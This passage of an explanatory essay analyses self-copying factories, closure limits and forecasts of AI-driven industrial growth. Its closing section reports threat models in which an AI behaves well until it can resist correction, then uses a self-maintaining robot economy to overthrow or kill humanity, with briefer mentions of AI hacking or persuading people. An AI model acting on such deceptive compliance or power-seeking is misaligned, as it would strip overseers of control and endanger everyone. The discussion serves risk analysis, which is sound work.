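The mass of the fabrication section, which has to make the parts for everything else, is the least certain. The 100-ton total was chosen partly for convenience, because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed and NASA's head had already used that figure in speeches. Some of the equipment also could not be made much smaller. The chemical design needs two acid-processing plants of 1.25 tons each, and the smallest practical size was about one ton.

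The study also assumed its copying time of one year, then estimated how heavy a seed would have to be to make 100 tons of machinery in that time. At 100 tons a year, copying the seed would take about a year and a half if it had to weigh 146 tons, and less than eight months if it had to weigh 63 tons.

The next table gives the study's growth projections. In the third column, each factory builds its own copy. In the fourth, all the factories work together on one new factory at a time, so each new one starts contributing sooner.

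| Working years | Calendar years | Output if each factory copies itself (tons a year) | Output if all cooperate (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 18 | 36 | 13 million | 3.7 billion |

Freitas and Gilbreath say that output could reach about a million tons a year in "just 10 years", but these are working years, each of which their table counts as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. Cooperation shortens the doubling time from one working year to 0.69, which is still 1.4 calendar years. The formula for cooperation also seems to leave out the year in which the first factory builds the second, so the figures in the last column are dated too early.

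The factories would multiply until their capacity matched demand, then switch to products such as oxygen, metals and solar cells. In one layout, each factory builds three copies and stops, which gives 40 factories after three generations. Crowding could slow growth before then, because a factory with neighbours on every side has no room to build another. Growth would then happen only at the edges, unless the designers left corridors for moving materials and machines outwards. Covering the whole Moon would take about 3 billion seed factories, or between 31 and 32 doublings.

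The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* describes a more optimistic design, a 37-ton lunar installation whose machine shop would copy the main equipment in 90 days. Nobody has tested either figure. The NASA team proposed starting on Earth with a robot that assembled its own duplicate from supplied parts. The duplicate would then have to build another, to show that it had inherited the ability. Later versions would start from metal bars and sheets, and finally from rock and soil. NASA's new leadership did not fund the programme.

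### What closure means

Whether a machine can copy itself depends on what its makers supply. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that produces a second working robot by inserting a fuse into one that is otherwise complete. Hardly anyone would call this manufacturing. Closure, the share of its own needs that a system can supply, measures how far a design goes beyond this minimal case.

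| Kind of closure | What the system must do without outside help |
|---|---|
| Materials | Extract every element and make every alloy and chemical it uses |
| Parts | Make every component, including components of the machines that make components |
| Energy | Build enough power supply to run itself and its copy |
| Information | Store the instructions, control the work and correct mistakes |

The system also has to make enough of everything quickly enough. A workshop that can make every part in its own design, but only one screw a day, would still take years to copy itself.

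If the system lacks a bearing grinder, its designers can add one, but then the system has to make the grinder's parts too. If the first design has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind, including the new ones, requires an average of 0.9 new kinds, the total eventually reaches 10,000. If the average is 1 or more, the number grows without limit. *Are self replicating machines feasible* therefore recommends standard parts that many machines can share. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) describes a lunar machine that would 3D-print its main components.

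Information may have become the easiest of the four kinds to store. The NASA team estimated that a description of the whole seed would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Controlling the work and correcting mistakes are much harder than storing the plans.

### Why 96% closure allows only 25-fold growth

Early studies of factories in space found that they could make 90–96% of what they needed from local materials. Engineers call the remainder "vitamins", after the small amounts of essential nutrients that the body cannot make. If a system makes a share c of its own mass, each ton of new machinery contains 1 − c tons of vitamins, so

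new machinery = vitamins/(1 − c)

If a system makes 96% of its new machinery by mass, each ton of imports allows 25 tons of new machinery. If the seed also counts as an import, the system's total mass stays below 25 times the total imported mass.

| Share of its own mass the system makes | New machinery per ton imported | Imports for 100,000 tons of new machinery |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,000 tons |
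| 96% | 25 tons | 4,000 tons |
| 99% | 100 tons | 1,000 tons |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tons | 100 tons |

This is the same arithmetic as in Binder's example, where people do one task in 20 and output can grow 20-fold. The limit rises if imports increase. But if rockets deliver a steady 100 tons a year, a system with 96% closure can add no more than 2,500 tons a year. A 100-ton seed that doubled every year would reach that limit in less than five years. Growth would then be linear, and once the system weighed 25,000 tons, doubling it would take ten years.

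The last few per cent are also the hardest to eliminate. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own machinery. Processing 2 to 14 kilograms would provide at least 90% of the elements it needed by mass. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms for the study's own design, which uses 18 elements, but nearly 3,000 kilograms for machinery with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry. The rarest elements account for almost all of the difference, so designers can greatly reduce the digging by avoiding them or bringing them from Earth.

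### Chips and precision parts

The parts that are hardest to make are often the lightest. *Off Planet Industry*, published in L5 News, describes a planned space factory that would get about 143,000 tons of material from the Moon and 4,900 tons from Earth. The imports from Earth include parts for microwave tubes and power converters, and 21 tons of dopants, the trace elements that give silicon its useful electrical properties. The factory would be 97% independent of Earth by mass, but it could not make working solar cells without the imported dopants.

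Chips need extremely pure materials, cleanrooms and long chains of specialised equipment. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* argues that early lunar bases could not reproduce these. The size of a chip plant is just as much of a problem. A small factory might use a few thousand chips a year, but a modern chip plant produces millions, and the system would also have to copy the machines inside it. NASA's table of masses lists an electronics plant at 3 tons, so the lower estimate for the whole fabrication section, 137 kilograms, evidently leaves it out.

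Older chip designs would be easier to make and might be good enough to control a lathe. Running a capable AI on them would be much harder, though the AI could stay in a distant data centre. Since chips weigh so little, importing them makes sense for almost any early design.

Precision parts pose a separate problem because each generation of machines might be slightly less accurate than the last. Between about 1750 and 1840, toolmakers solved this problem by learning to make precise tools with less precise ones. For example, rubbing three metal plates against each other in pairs gradually makes all three flat, even if none was flat at the start. A self-copying workshop could use such methods in every generation, though they would take extra time. Even so, the NASA study lists ball bearings and measuring instruments as likely vitamins.

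### RepRap

The best-known attempt to build such a machine is RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer and colleagues at the University of Bath developed and released as a free design. It prints plastic parts, including many of its own. These made up about 48% of the components in the first two models. The owner had to buy the rest, such as metal rods, nuts, bearings, motors and electronics.

Later versions could print somewhat more of themselves. The RepRap project's website gives a figure of 70%, and the project hopes that future models will print their own circuits, "though not their electronic chips". One design, Snappy, replaces belts and bearings with printed parts and can print 73% of itself by volume. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the share depends on whether one counts parts or volume. Counting parts also treats a motor as a single part, however hard it is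 to make.

People had to assemble RepRap printers, which took more than nine hours of careful work according to *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, a proposal for a robot that would build its own copy from parts ordered online. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* calls RepRap about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, because making parts is half of the problem and it makes half of its parts.

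RepRap still spread quickly. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. From a single printer, that would be a doubling every two and a half months. But people bought the parts and assembled the printers, so the figure mostly measures how fast enthusiasm spread among hobbyists.

Few RepRap owners went on to print more printers. Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) puts the share at "an infinitesimal percentage" and says that a mass-produced descendant of RepRap cost much less than printing and building one at home. The Czech company Prusa Research does use large groups of its printers to make parts for new ones, but it does so as an ordinary company with suppliers and staff.

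Any self-copying machine on Earth has a serious problem, because a machine that can make everything is usually worse at each job than one designed for that job. Readers of *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots* raised this objection, and one asked why anybody would not simply order the finished robot. The author replied that self-copying would be cheaper where shipping is very expensive, where demand changes suddenly or where equipment often needs replacing. The first condition applies more strongly on the Moon than anywhere on Earth.

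### A machine shop in a one-metre box

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a post on the online forum LessWrong by the engineer Carl Feynman (2024), proposes a machine shop called the "Autofac" that would weigh 50 kilograms and fill about a cubic metre. A two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall would use a mill, a lathe, an oven and other tools, each about a fifth of the usual size. AI in a distant data centre would control it. Given 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, the shop would build a copy of itself in about five weeks.

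Feynman starts with the price of ordinary machine tools, subtracts the cost of the steel and treats everything left as wages. This suggests that one machinist would need about a year to build a full-size shop, and a professional machinist thought that was about right. Feynman then makes three adjustments:

- making everything five times smaller divides the time by five
- working day and night divides it by four
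- a robot clumsier than a person doubles it

The result is a tenth of a year, or 5.2 weeks. At that rate, one shop would become about 1,000 in a year and about a billion in three years.

A cutting tool in a shop built at one-fifth scale has a fifth as far to travel. If it moves at the same speed as a full-size tool, it finishes in a fifth of the time. The small shop makes much less in total, but five times as much relative to its weight. Feynman suggests making copies at the smallest size for as long as possible, and only then using them to build larger shops that can make full-size products.

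Not everything speeds up this way.

| Process | Effect of making everything five times smaller |
|---|---|
| Cutting, drilling and turning | About five times faster |
| Handling and fitting parts | Shorter movements, but just as many steps and decisions |
| Electric motors | Take up more of the machine |
| Heat treatment | A small oven loses more heat for its size |
| Steelmaking | Impractical below a minimum size, because molten steel cools too fast |
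| Making and delivering chips | No change |

Accuracy is another limit. A gap of 10 micrometres in a full-size bearing becomes 2 micrometres in the small one, but specks of dust stay the same size.

The five-week estimate assumes that all of the work speeds up. The next table keeps Feynman's other adjustments but changes that share.

| Share of the work that becomes five times faster | Time to make a copy |
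|---|---|
| All | 5 weeks |
| 90% | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 16 weeks |
| None | 26 weeks |

Feynman's starting estimate of one year of work could also be too low. Factories that make machine tools have specialised equipment, so the price of a lathe may include less labour than a machinist with general tools would need to build one. Feynman acknowledges this possibility. If general tools made the work take three times as long, five weeks would become about 16 even with perfect scaling. A copying time of a few months therefore seems more plausible than five weeks, if the robot can do the work at all.

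In comments on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, readers with manufacturing experience doubted that such a machine could copy itself. One described a company that had tried for more than a decade to automate its machining fully. Its equipment often ran unattended for six hours or more, but people still had to change worn cutting tips and pull out tangles of metal shavings. The commenter thought a robot that could do these jobs would make machining far cheaper. The same would be true in an ordinary factory, so the AI and the robot hands matter more to growth than fitting everything in a box.

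#### Feeding a billion small shops

At first, the Autofac makes none of its own materials. Feynman plans for groups of shops to build steel mills and windmills. Each new shop would then need only a one-kilogram "starter pack" of electronics, grinding wheels and other parts not made of steel. Feynman guesses that the smallest practical steel mill would melt a cubic metre at a time, enough to supply 15,000 shops.

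A shop that imports one kilogram in 50 has 98% closure by mass. But for the number of shops to grow from half a billion to a billion in five weeks, outside suppliers would have to deliver half a billion starter packs, up from 250 million in the previous five weeks. The factories that made the packs would have to double as fast as the shops. Ordinary companies could not build chip plants or electronics factories nearly that fast, so growth would soon slow to the pace of the suppliers.

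The packs would also make up most of the cost. At $1,000 each, a billion packs would cost $1 trillion. Electricity would be another large expense, since a billion shops, each using 3 kilowatts continuously, would need 3 terawatts, not far below the world's present average electricity output.

Some readers also objected that a simplified shop wastes resources. Manufacturers use plastic casings and carbide cutting tools because these are cheaper overall than making everything from steel. Feynman answered that the aim is to copy the shop as quickly as possible, and that some waste is acceptable if the products are worth more than the inputs. This is a good answer while growth is very fast, for the same reason that short-lived machines make sense in Binder's model. If suppliers slow growth to a doubling every year or two, the waste matters much more.

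### Could a small set of industries grow on its own?

A set of mines, mills and factories larger than a one-metre box but smaller than the whole world economy might be able to grow without much outside help. Freitas and Gilbreath call the minimum size of such a self-sufficient "machine economy" unknown. Feynman writes that the smallest system that can physically reproduce itself is the entire economy, and gets around this by buying the difficult inputs.

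Machines surely do not need the entire economy to copy themselves. One reader pointed out that the world could stop making pianos and still make everything else. Robots also do not need restaurants or schools. Since a society can make all its own machines, the machines that make other machines must be a smaller group within its economy.

The remaining industries depend heavily on one another. Almost every factory needs steel, concrete, copper wire, lubricants and electronics, and the makers of each need most of the others. An independent group would therefore need to include nearly all of heavy industry and make each product about as cheaply as the rest of the world does. Otherwise, its owners would save money by buying from outside, and the group would no longer be independent.

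Many of these plants also have a minimum practical size. The von Neumann growth rate calculation ignores this by assuming that an economy half the size can use the same methods. This assumption is harmless for an economy as large as America's, which already has steelworks and chemical plants. But in a compact system, one steel mill or chip plant could be bigger than everything else combined. A small independent group would have to use less efficient methods and would probably grow more slowly than a large one.

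A compact self-copying system would also start far behind existing industry. Suppose the existing economy doubles every 1.2 years and the self-copying system starts at a billionth of the economy's size. To catch up within ten years, the system would have to double 38 times, or about once every three months, which means growing much faster than the network that supplies its chips. On Earth, automating existing industry therefore looks like the quicker way to reach large output, even if a self-copying workshop turns out to be possible.

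In practice, a growing group of industries would sell some of its output and buy what it could not make well. Complete independence would matter for a base on the Moon or Mars, where every imported kilogram is expensive, and for a country under embargo, such as one that broke an international agreement to restrain robot production. The larger an industrial base must be to be independent, the easier such agreements would be to enforce.

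### What people would still do

Most of the human work on a self-copying system comes before the first copy, whereas in factories run by people it grows with output. The design work could be enormous, since the 1980 summer study alone took about 10,000 hours and produced only an outline. Designers also cannot finish the specification before they start, because each machine they add is another that the system must be able to make.

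People would also have to decide whether to let such a machine multiply. Freitas and Gilbreath retell a story by the physicist Freeman Dyson about a machine that builds copies of itself from desert rock and sunlight and generates electricity for sale. After a bitter debate, Congress lets the machines spread across the American West, on condition that each one keeps a record of the original landscape and restores the land if it leaves. Feynman proposes starting on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, which has room for more than a billion Autofacs and is home to about 15,000 people. Getting their consent would matter much more before the first machine arrived than after the number of machines had doubled 20 times.

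Even small amounts of human help add up as the number of shops grows. The Autofac would ask a person whenever it met a problem it could not solve, and Feynman notes that the help each shop gets would have to fall exponentially as their number grew. If each new shop needed one minute of help, going from half a billion shops to a billion in five weeks would take about 42,000 people working full time. Sharing each answer with every other shop would reduce the work if most problems had come up before.

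People could choose to keep more control than the machines needed to operate. Workers on Earth could direct the NASA factory's robots, or a computer could handle routine work under human supervision. Designers could also keep the instructions on Earth and transmit them as needed, so no machine carried a complete description of itself. If the chips were imported, people could stop further copying by withholding them, although existing machines would keep running. A fully closed system could grow further, but its owners would need some other way to stop it.

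## Growth directed and redesigned by superintelligent AI

A fully automated economy might double every year or two with machines that engineers already know how to build. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work, could also design new machines. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought think the doubling time could then fall to weeks or even days. Other estimates support their starting speed of a year or two. Those faster speeds depend on everything else in the economy improving as quickly as robots do.

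They expect three stages.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Forethought's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following AI instructions | Output rises about tenfold, once |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Output doubles in about a year at first, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Output doubles in days or weeks |

People would do the manual work at first because AI can learn office work sooner. Written records of office work are plentiful, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. A company that trains a capable AI can also run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to build millions of robots.

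Some people doubt that superintelligence would arrive so far ahead of the robots. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes their view that smarter AI needs more chips, so AI and chip factories would improve each other gradually over decades. Others reply that about half of AI's recent progress came from better algorithms, which need no new factories. The sceptics answer that researchers also need chips to test algorithms. If the sceptics are right, the first two stages would overlap.

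### People following AI instructions

In the first stage, manual workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones. AI would watch the work, advise each person in real time, and coordinate large projects by tracking everyone on them. Forethought notes that the gain might come with a loss of freedom.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Workers perform more like the best workers | About 2 times |
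| Firms perform more like the best firms | About 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | About 2 times |
| All three together | About 10 times (12 before rounding) |

Some evidence supports the first two figures. In studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. Improving a firm's productivity by two standard deviations, which would put an average firm among the top few per cent, multiplies its output by 1.7 to 3.7. The last figure is a guess, and people who move from office jobs to manual work might be slow at it.

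A larger problem is that people need machines to work with. Ten times as much labour would add little to the output of a steelworks whose furnaces already run at capacity. Binder's growth rates for different plant hours imply that American plants could roughly double their output by running every hour of the week, and would raise it by less than half in a wartime emergency. The rest of the tenfold rise would come only as new plants were built. Tenfold is therefore better understood as a ceiling on what a well-directed human workforce could eventually make, like the 20-fold ceiling in Binder's example, than as a sudden jump.

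### Two estimates of the first doubling

For the second stage, Forethought starts with the value added by American manufacturers, which was $2.6 trillion in 2022. They used plant and equipment worth $5.4 trillion. (The note misprints both figures as billions.) If all the added value took the form of new plant and equipment, manufacturers would need 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to match their existing stock. New plant would start producing before then, so with continuous reinvestment the stock would double in 0.69 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years.

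Forethought makes several adjustments to its estimated doubling time of two years. Robots would cost something, but less than the workers they replace, and they would keep factories running at night. Better management by AI might then make growth two to four times as fast, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less. This last adjustment is scaled down from the estimated gains in the first stage, so it too rests on comparisons between human workers and between human-run firms.

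The calculation also leaves out the mines, power plants and builders that new factories need. Binder's calculation includes them and gives 1.1 years, assuming free labour and ordinary plant hours. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are not independent, since Binder suggested the approach to Davidson and Hadshar.

Forethought's second estimate, described in the first section, assumes that a $100,000 robot does $240,000 of work a year. That is a $40,000 wage, tripled because the robot works day and night and doubled because it works as well as the best people. The cost of new factories lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. The two-year figure holds even if the whole $100,000 is factory costs. Spreading those costs over two years instead of ten raises them to $500,000 per robot, which is about what the robot's work is worth over two years ($480,000). Forethought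 gives this estimate less weight than the first.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar pair of estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They suppose that an automated factory can build an equivalent factory in two years and spends three-quarters of its time doing so. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years. They also consider a $100,000 robot that does $250,000 of work a year and costs $25,000 a year to run.

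| Estimate | What it counts | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, from factories | Manufacturing plant | 2 years, or 1 year or less with AI management |
| Forethought, from robots | A robot and its share of new factories | 1–2 years, or 1 year or less with cheap AI |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, from factories | Time to build a factory | 2.5 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, from robots | The robot alone | Less than 6 months |
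| Binder, emergency hours | The whole economy, with delays | 1.2 years |

The shortest figure is only a payback time, which leaves out the factories.

Forethought's note is also inconsistent about how long the first doubling would take. It gives about a year in the main text, but "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix. The appendix estimate comes just after reasons to expect the faster end of the range, such as that people would be helping and companies could convert existing factories. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have also doubled about every two years when demand was high. Whether the first doubling takes one year or three affects every later date in the forecast.

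### Why growth might speed up

Since halving costs roughly doubles the growth rate, Forethought collects estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The estimates are 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy, about 3 for the whole economy and only 0.2 for computer chips, an exception. Forethought expects 1 to 5 for robots. Todd's 20% learning rate corresponds to about three doublings, and the 12% fall in Unitree's prices to more than five.

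Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 1.5 years, and the three after that take nine months. The periods add up to

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

After six years, the formula gives infinite output. The next table shows how this date changes with the assumptions.

| Doublings needed to halve costs | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 3 years |
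|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 18 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 30 years |

Real output cannot become infinite, but the sum shows how a forecast can start with yearly doubling and reach weekly doubling within a decade. By the end of the sixth period, after 5.9 years, output has doubled 18 times and the next doubling takes six days.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect some kind of acceleration in growth. Twice as many factories can make twice as many products. If those factories have also built twice as many AI systems, and the extra AI improves efficiency at all, output more than doubles. A shortage of chips eventually limits improvements to AI software, but an industry that builds its own chips and robots could keep accelerating until natural resources became scarce.

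Samuel Hammond objects, in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, that research keeps getting harder. Forethought's estimate already allows for some of this, because its figure of three doublings for the whole economy comes from the same work on falling research productivity. But that figure counts doublings of research spending, not of units produced, so it applies to robots only if research doubles whenever the number of robots does.

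#### When some costs fall slowly

The six-year sum also assumes that all costs fall at the same rate. The next table starts with a one-year doubling time and splits the cost of expansion into two halves. The first half falls by 50% every three doublings. The second falls at the same rate, by 50% every nine doublings, or not at all. Each entry gives the years elapsed, followed by the time the next doubling takes.

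| Doublings so far | All costs fall quickly | Half fall slowly | Half never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years; 6 months | 3 years; 8 months | 3 years; 9 months |
| 9 | 5.3 years; 6.5 weeks | 6.3 years; 3.8 months | 7.1 years; 6.8 months |
| 18 | 5.9 years; 6 days | 8.4 years; 7 weeks | 12 years; 6.1 months |

If half the economy does not learn at all, the economy never doubles faster than once every six months. Even if that half learns slowly, the eighteenth doubling takes several times longer than in the simple sum.

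The slower columns are more realistic. Robots and computing are only about 7% of the capital in Binder's calculation, so cheaper robots alone would hardly speed up growth. Construction, machine tools and metals would have to get cheaper too, and they start at a disadvantage because their cumulative production is harder to double. The world has made so few humanoids that it can double the total quickly, but after centuries of steelmaking, doubling the total for steel takes a huge amount of new steel.

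Delays would also become more important. If new capital took an average of one month to enter service, machines would have to make their own equivalent in half a day for the economy to double every week. Without the delay, ten days would be enough.

#### How many doublings would fit on Earth

Forethought considers whether Earth would fill up with robots before growth became this fast. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoids that had been built when Forethought wrote, or 30 doublings. Extending the learning curves that far gives doubling times of a few days in its cautious case, a few hours in its middle case and less than a second in its aggressive case. The curves clearly stop being useful at some point before 30 doublings, because no factory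 could build anything in less than a second.

The count of 30 doublings is misleading because humanoids start from almost nothing, while the economy around them is already large. People already use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so reaching 5% would take only nine doublings. After nine doublings in the table above, the next one takes between six and a half weeks and seven months. Doubling in days would require faster learning, or a change in production methods that does not depend on experience.

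Forethought acknowledges that its calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, and that any of these could hold back growth if its cost fell slowly.

### Fruit flies, rats and duckweed

Forethought also draws on biology to support doubling in days or weeks. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days at 29°C, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become about 200 in eight days. A rat population takes about six weeks to double in good conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse add duckweed, a floating plant that can double in less than 48 hours, and a bacterium that doubles in under ten minutes.

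Davidson and Hadshar prefer animals with brains to bacteria, which may be too simple to help build an economy. But they admit that even flies may be unsuitable. Unlike a computer, a fly cannot be programmed to do a task such as assembling a gearbox.

Flies and rats also eat food full of ready-made proteins and sugars, much as von Neumann's automaton found finished parts floating around it. This objection is weaker against duckweed, which collects its own energy and materials from light, water, air and dissolved minerals and can still double in two days. But duckweed grows at pond temperature and doesn't have to make steel, motors or power lines.

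Forethought suggests that fast-growing machines could multiply first and then switch to building more complicated ones. This would provide plenty of workers, but the supply of furnaces and power plants would still limit growth unless those could multiply just as quickly.

Forethought treats the animal figures as an upper limit on speed, but evolution was not a search for the fastest possible machine. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, evolution cannot accept a loss now to build infrastructure that brings gains later, though engineers can. The animals show that some complicated things can copy themselves in days, so no general law prevents it. But they are little evidence of how fast an industrial economy could do so.

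### A solar grid that doubles in two weeks

A better test is how quickly a power system could produce the energy needed to build another one, which Binder examines in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that depends on such panels can grow by at most 10% a day, so it could double in about a week at the fastest.

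Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Most of the energy savings therefore have to come from using less material.

Binder's design, worked out with help from the AI model Claude, replaces glass solar panels with a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would roll the film out over the ground and staple it down. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well, would generate power. Batteries made mostly from iron ore would store it for the night, and aluminium lines would carry it 1,000 kilometres. Everything would be designed to last about one year instead of 25, because in a fast-growing economy nearly all equipment is new.

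The materials and assembly for this grid have an energy payback time of 10.4 days. Factories to make the grid take energy as well, and the faster the economy grows, the less output each factory has produced so far to spread that energy over. Binder combines the two as

10.4·g + 154·g² = 1

where g is the growth rate per day. The first term is the energy in the grid and the second is the energy in the factories. The solution is g = 0.054, or a doubling time of 13 days.

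| Power system | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Solar power with present methods | 13 months |
| New design, grid only | 7 days |
| New design, with the factories that make it | 13 days |
| New design, with factories and delays | 16 days |

The estimate ranges from about ten days to a month, depending on whether it adds up to 12 days of transport at every step and whether it includes batteries or long power lines.

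The 13-day estimate is fairly robust to errors in the design. Present aluminium smelters, for example, have 2.4 times as much embodied energy per unit of output as Binder's stripped-down version. If the same were true of every factory in the calculation, the estimate would rise to about 17 days. A greater uncertainty is whether the parts would last a year. Tests of the battery's catalyst have run for only hundreds of hours, and nobody makes the two-layer perovskite panels on a large scale.

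The two-week figure applies only to energy. With present methods for everything else and fossil fuels for power, Binder's economy doubles in about seven months, before counting delays. Completely free energy would shorten that only to five and a half months. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with a faster grid, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains.

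Growth this fast would also be brief. Covering all the land on Earth with the new panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts, compared with Binder's current figure of 18 terawatts. That is a little over eight doublings, which would take about four and a half months at 16 days each. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the panels' perovskite contains, would run out after two or three doublings unless engineers changed the design or extracted iodine from seawater. Space-based solar farms could supply far more energy, but launching them would add delays.

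Very small machines would still face these limits if they had to store power overnight or send it across a country. Binder cannot rule out that energy production could double every few days if the machines did all their work where the sunlight fell.

### Better robots or better designs?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on molecular machines, argues that AI would change industry more by redesigning products and production than by controlling robots. The thin solar grid is an example. A robot with perfect hands could install today's glass panels faster, but the panels would still take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Most of the gain from Binder's grid comes from how little has to be manufactured.

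Redesign can also make robot control easier. Binder notes that production requires dexterity because engineers designed it for workers with hands. A drill that fits directly onto a robot arm doesn't need fingers to hold it. Humanoids would be most useful at the start, while factories still had tools and doorways built for people, and less useful as new factories replaced the old ones.

Redesign also reduces the materials needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume 5.5 tons of copper per megawatt of solar capacity, as in present solar farms, and calculate that a 100-fold rise in the world's energy supply would need 20 billion tons, three times their estimate of all copper reserves and resources. Binder's design needs about 0.9 tons per megawatt of average output.

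Forethought's third stage takes redesign much further, to machines that would build objects by guiding individual molecules. Forethought cites Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a detailed engineering study of such machines. Living cells already make proteins this way, so some forms of the technology are possible. No one has built a general version, and there is no growth data for estimating how quickly one could copy itself. The estimate for this stage is therefore much less certain than the one for robot factories.

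In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a superintelligent AI designs new robots in 2028 while companies buy car factories and convert them. Production heads towards a million robots a month by the middle of that year, counting humanoids, self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment. That is 12 million a year, slightly above the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids after three years of very high demand. Superhuman design could shorten the three years, for instance with joints that need fewer precision gears. To reach the same output in about half a year, suppliers would also need machines and buildings that do not exist yet.

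### What superintelligence adds

Yearly doubling does not require superintelligence, since Binder's calculation assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do human jobs. Superintelligence would mainly add better management and faster design.

Better management gives a limited gain, because even a perfectly run steelworks has to melt steel. Faster design could keep improving growth for longer, but new designs need to be tested. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that labour makes up about 70% of research spending, with equipment and materials making up the rest. Using this share, they calculate that making technology advance ten times as fast would take about 22 times as much intellectual work if experiments grew along with it, or about 80 times as much with no additional experiments.

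They expect AI to provide far more than that. But their formula lets thinking replace experiments without limit, which may be too optimistic. A chip engineer waiting months for the next batch of wafers cannot replace them with more thought unless a simulation is accurate enough. Jones and Tonetti would expect such weak links to control the pace. Buildings and solar film should be easier to test than chips, since a prototype takes days or weeks.

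#### If people approve the designs

Most of these gains would remain if people set the goals and approved new designs. Suppose each halving of costs needs one new generation of designs, and people take six months to review it. In the six-year example, costs halve after three years, then after another 1.5 years, then after another nine months. The reviews could fit within those periods without slowing growth. After that, each review would take longer than the growth needed for the next halving. Shortening the doubling time from six and a half weeks to six days would take 18 months instead of eight.

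| Gain | What remains if people set goals and approve designs |
|---|---|
| No human labour in production | All of it |
| Better management | Most of it, if AI can run the factories between approvals |
| Faster design | All of it at first, less once reviews take longer than growth |
| Very small self-copying machines | Depends on whether people approve them at all |

The quality of the reviews is a bigger worry than how long they take. If people could not understand a design, they would have to rely on tests or on another AI's assessment. Approval would then be a formality unless they were willing to refuse designs nobody could explain, and refusing them would slow growth somewhat.

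People would also need different rules for setting goals. A parliament that voted once a year on how much output to reinvest could keep control of an economy that doubled annually. If industry doubled every 16 days, it would be on course to grow about seven million-fold between votes, though it would probably run out of land first. A limit on total energy use or factory area would give people firmer control, because it would apply however quickly the factories grew.

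### Speed and the risk of AI takeover

Davidson and Hadshar think that, other things being equal, faster industrial growth would let AI overthrow humanity sooner. Many of the ways it might do so require controlling new physical infrastructure, such as robot factories or weapons. An AI that wanted to get rid of people today would need them to repair power plants and make chips. A robot economy that could maintain itself would end that dependence.

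MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why people might not see the danger in time. Developers now look for bad behaviour in AI systems and train them to avoid it, but this becomes harder once AI can do things its developers do not understand. An AI with goals of its own might behave well until it had enough power to stop anyone from correcting it. In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, AI systems cooperate with people while the robot economy grows, then kill them in 2030.

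The speed of growth determines how long people would have to respond. An automated industry that starts at 1% of the size of the rest of the economy would take almost seven years to match it if it doubled every year, but only about three and a half months if it doubled every 16 days. Governments could investigate accidents and change the rules several times in seven years, but they might not finish a single inquiry in three and a half months.

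Sceptics can object to this argument from opposite sides. Some might say that essential human work or slow experiments will hold growth to a few per cent a year, as Jones and Tonetti expect for decades if AI follows past patterns. AI would then depend on people for a long time. Others might say that an AI capable enough to take over might not need many factories, because it could break into computer systems, persuade or pay people to act for it, or design a biological weapon. In that case slow growth in manufacturing would offer little protection, although an AI that still needed people to make its chips would have a reason to keep them alive.

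The argument also assumes that the AI has harmful goals, and faster factories would not give it those goals. If developers could reliably give AI the goals they intended, rapid growth would instead bring abundance sooner, though whoever controlled the AI might still misuse it. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, just over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from uncontrolled AI at 10% or more.

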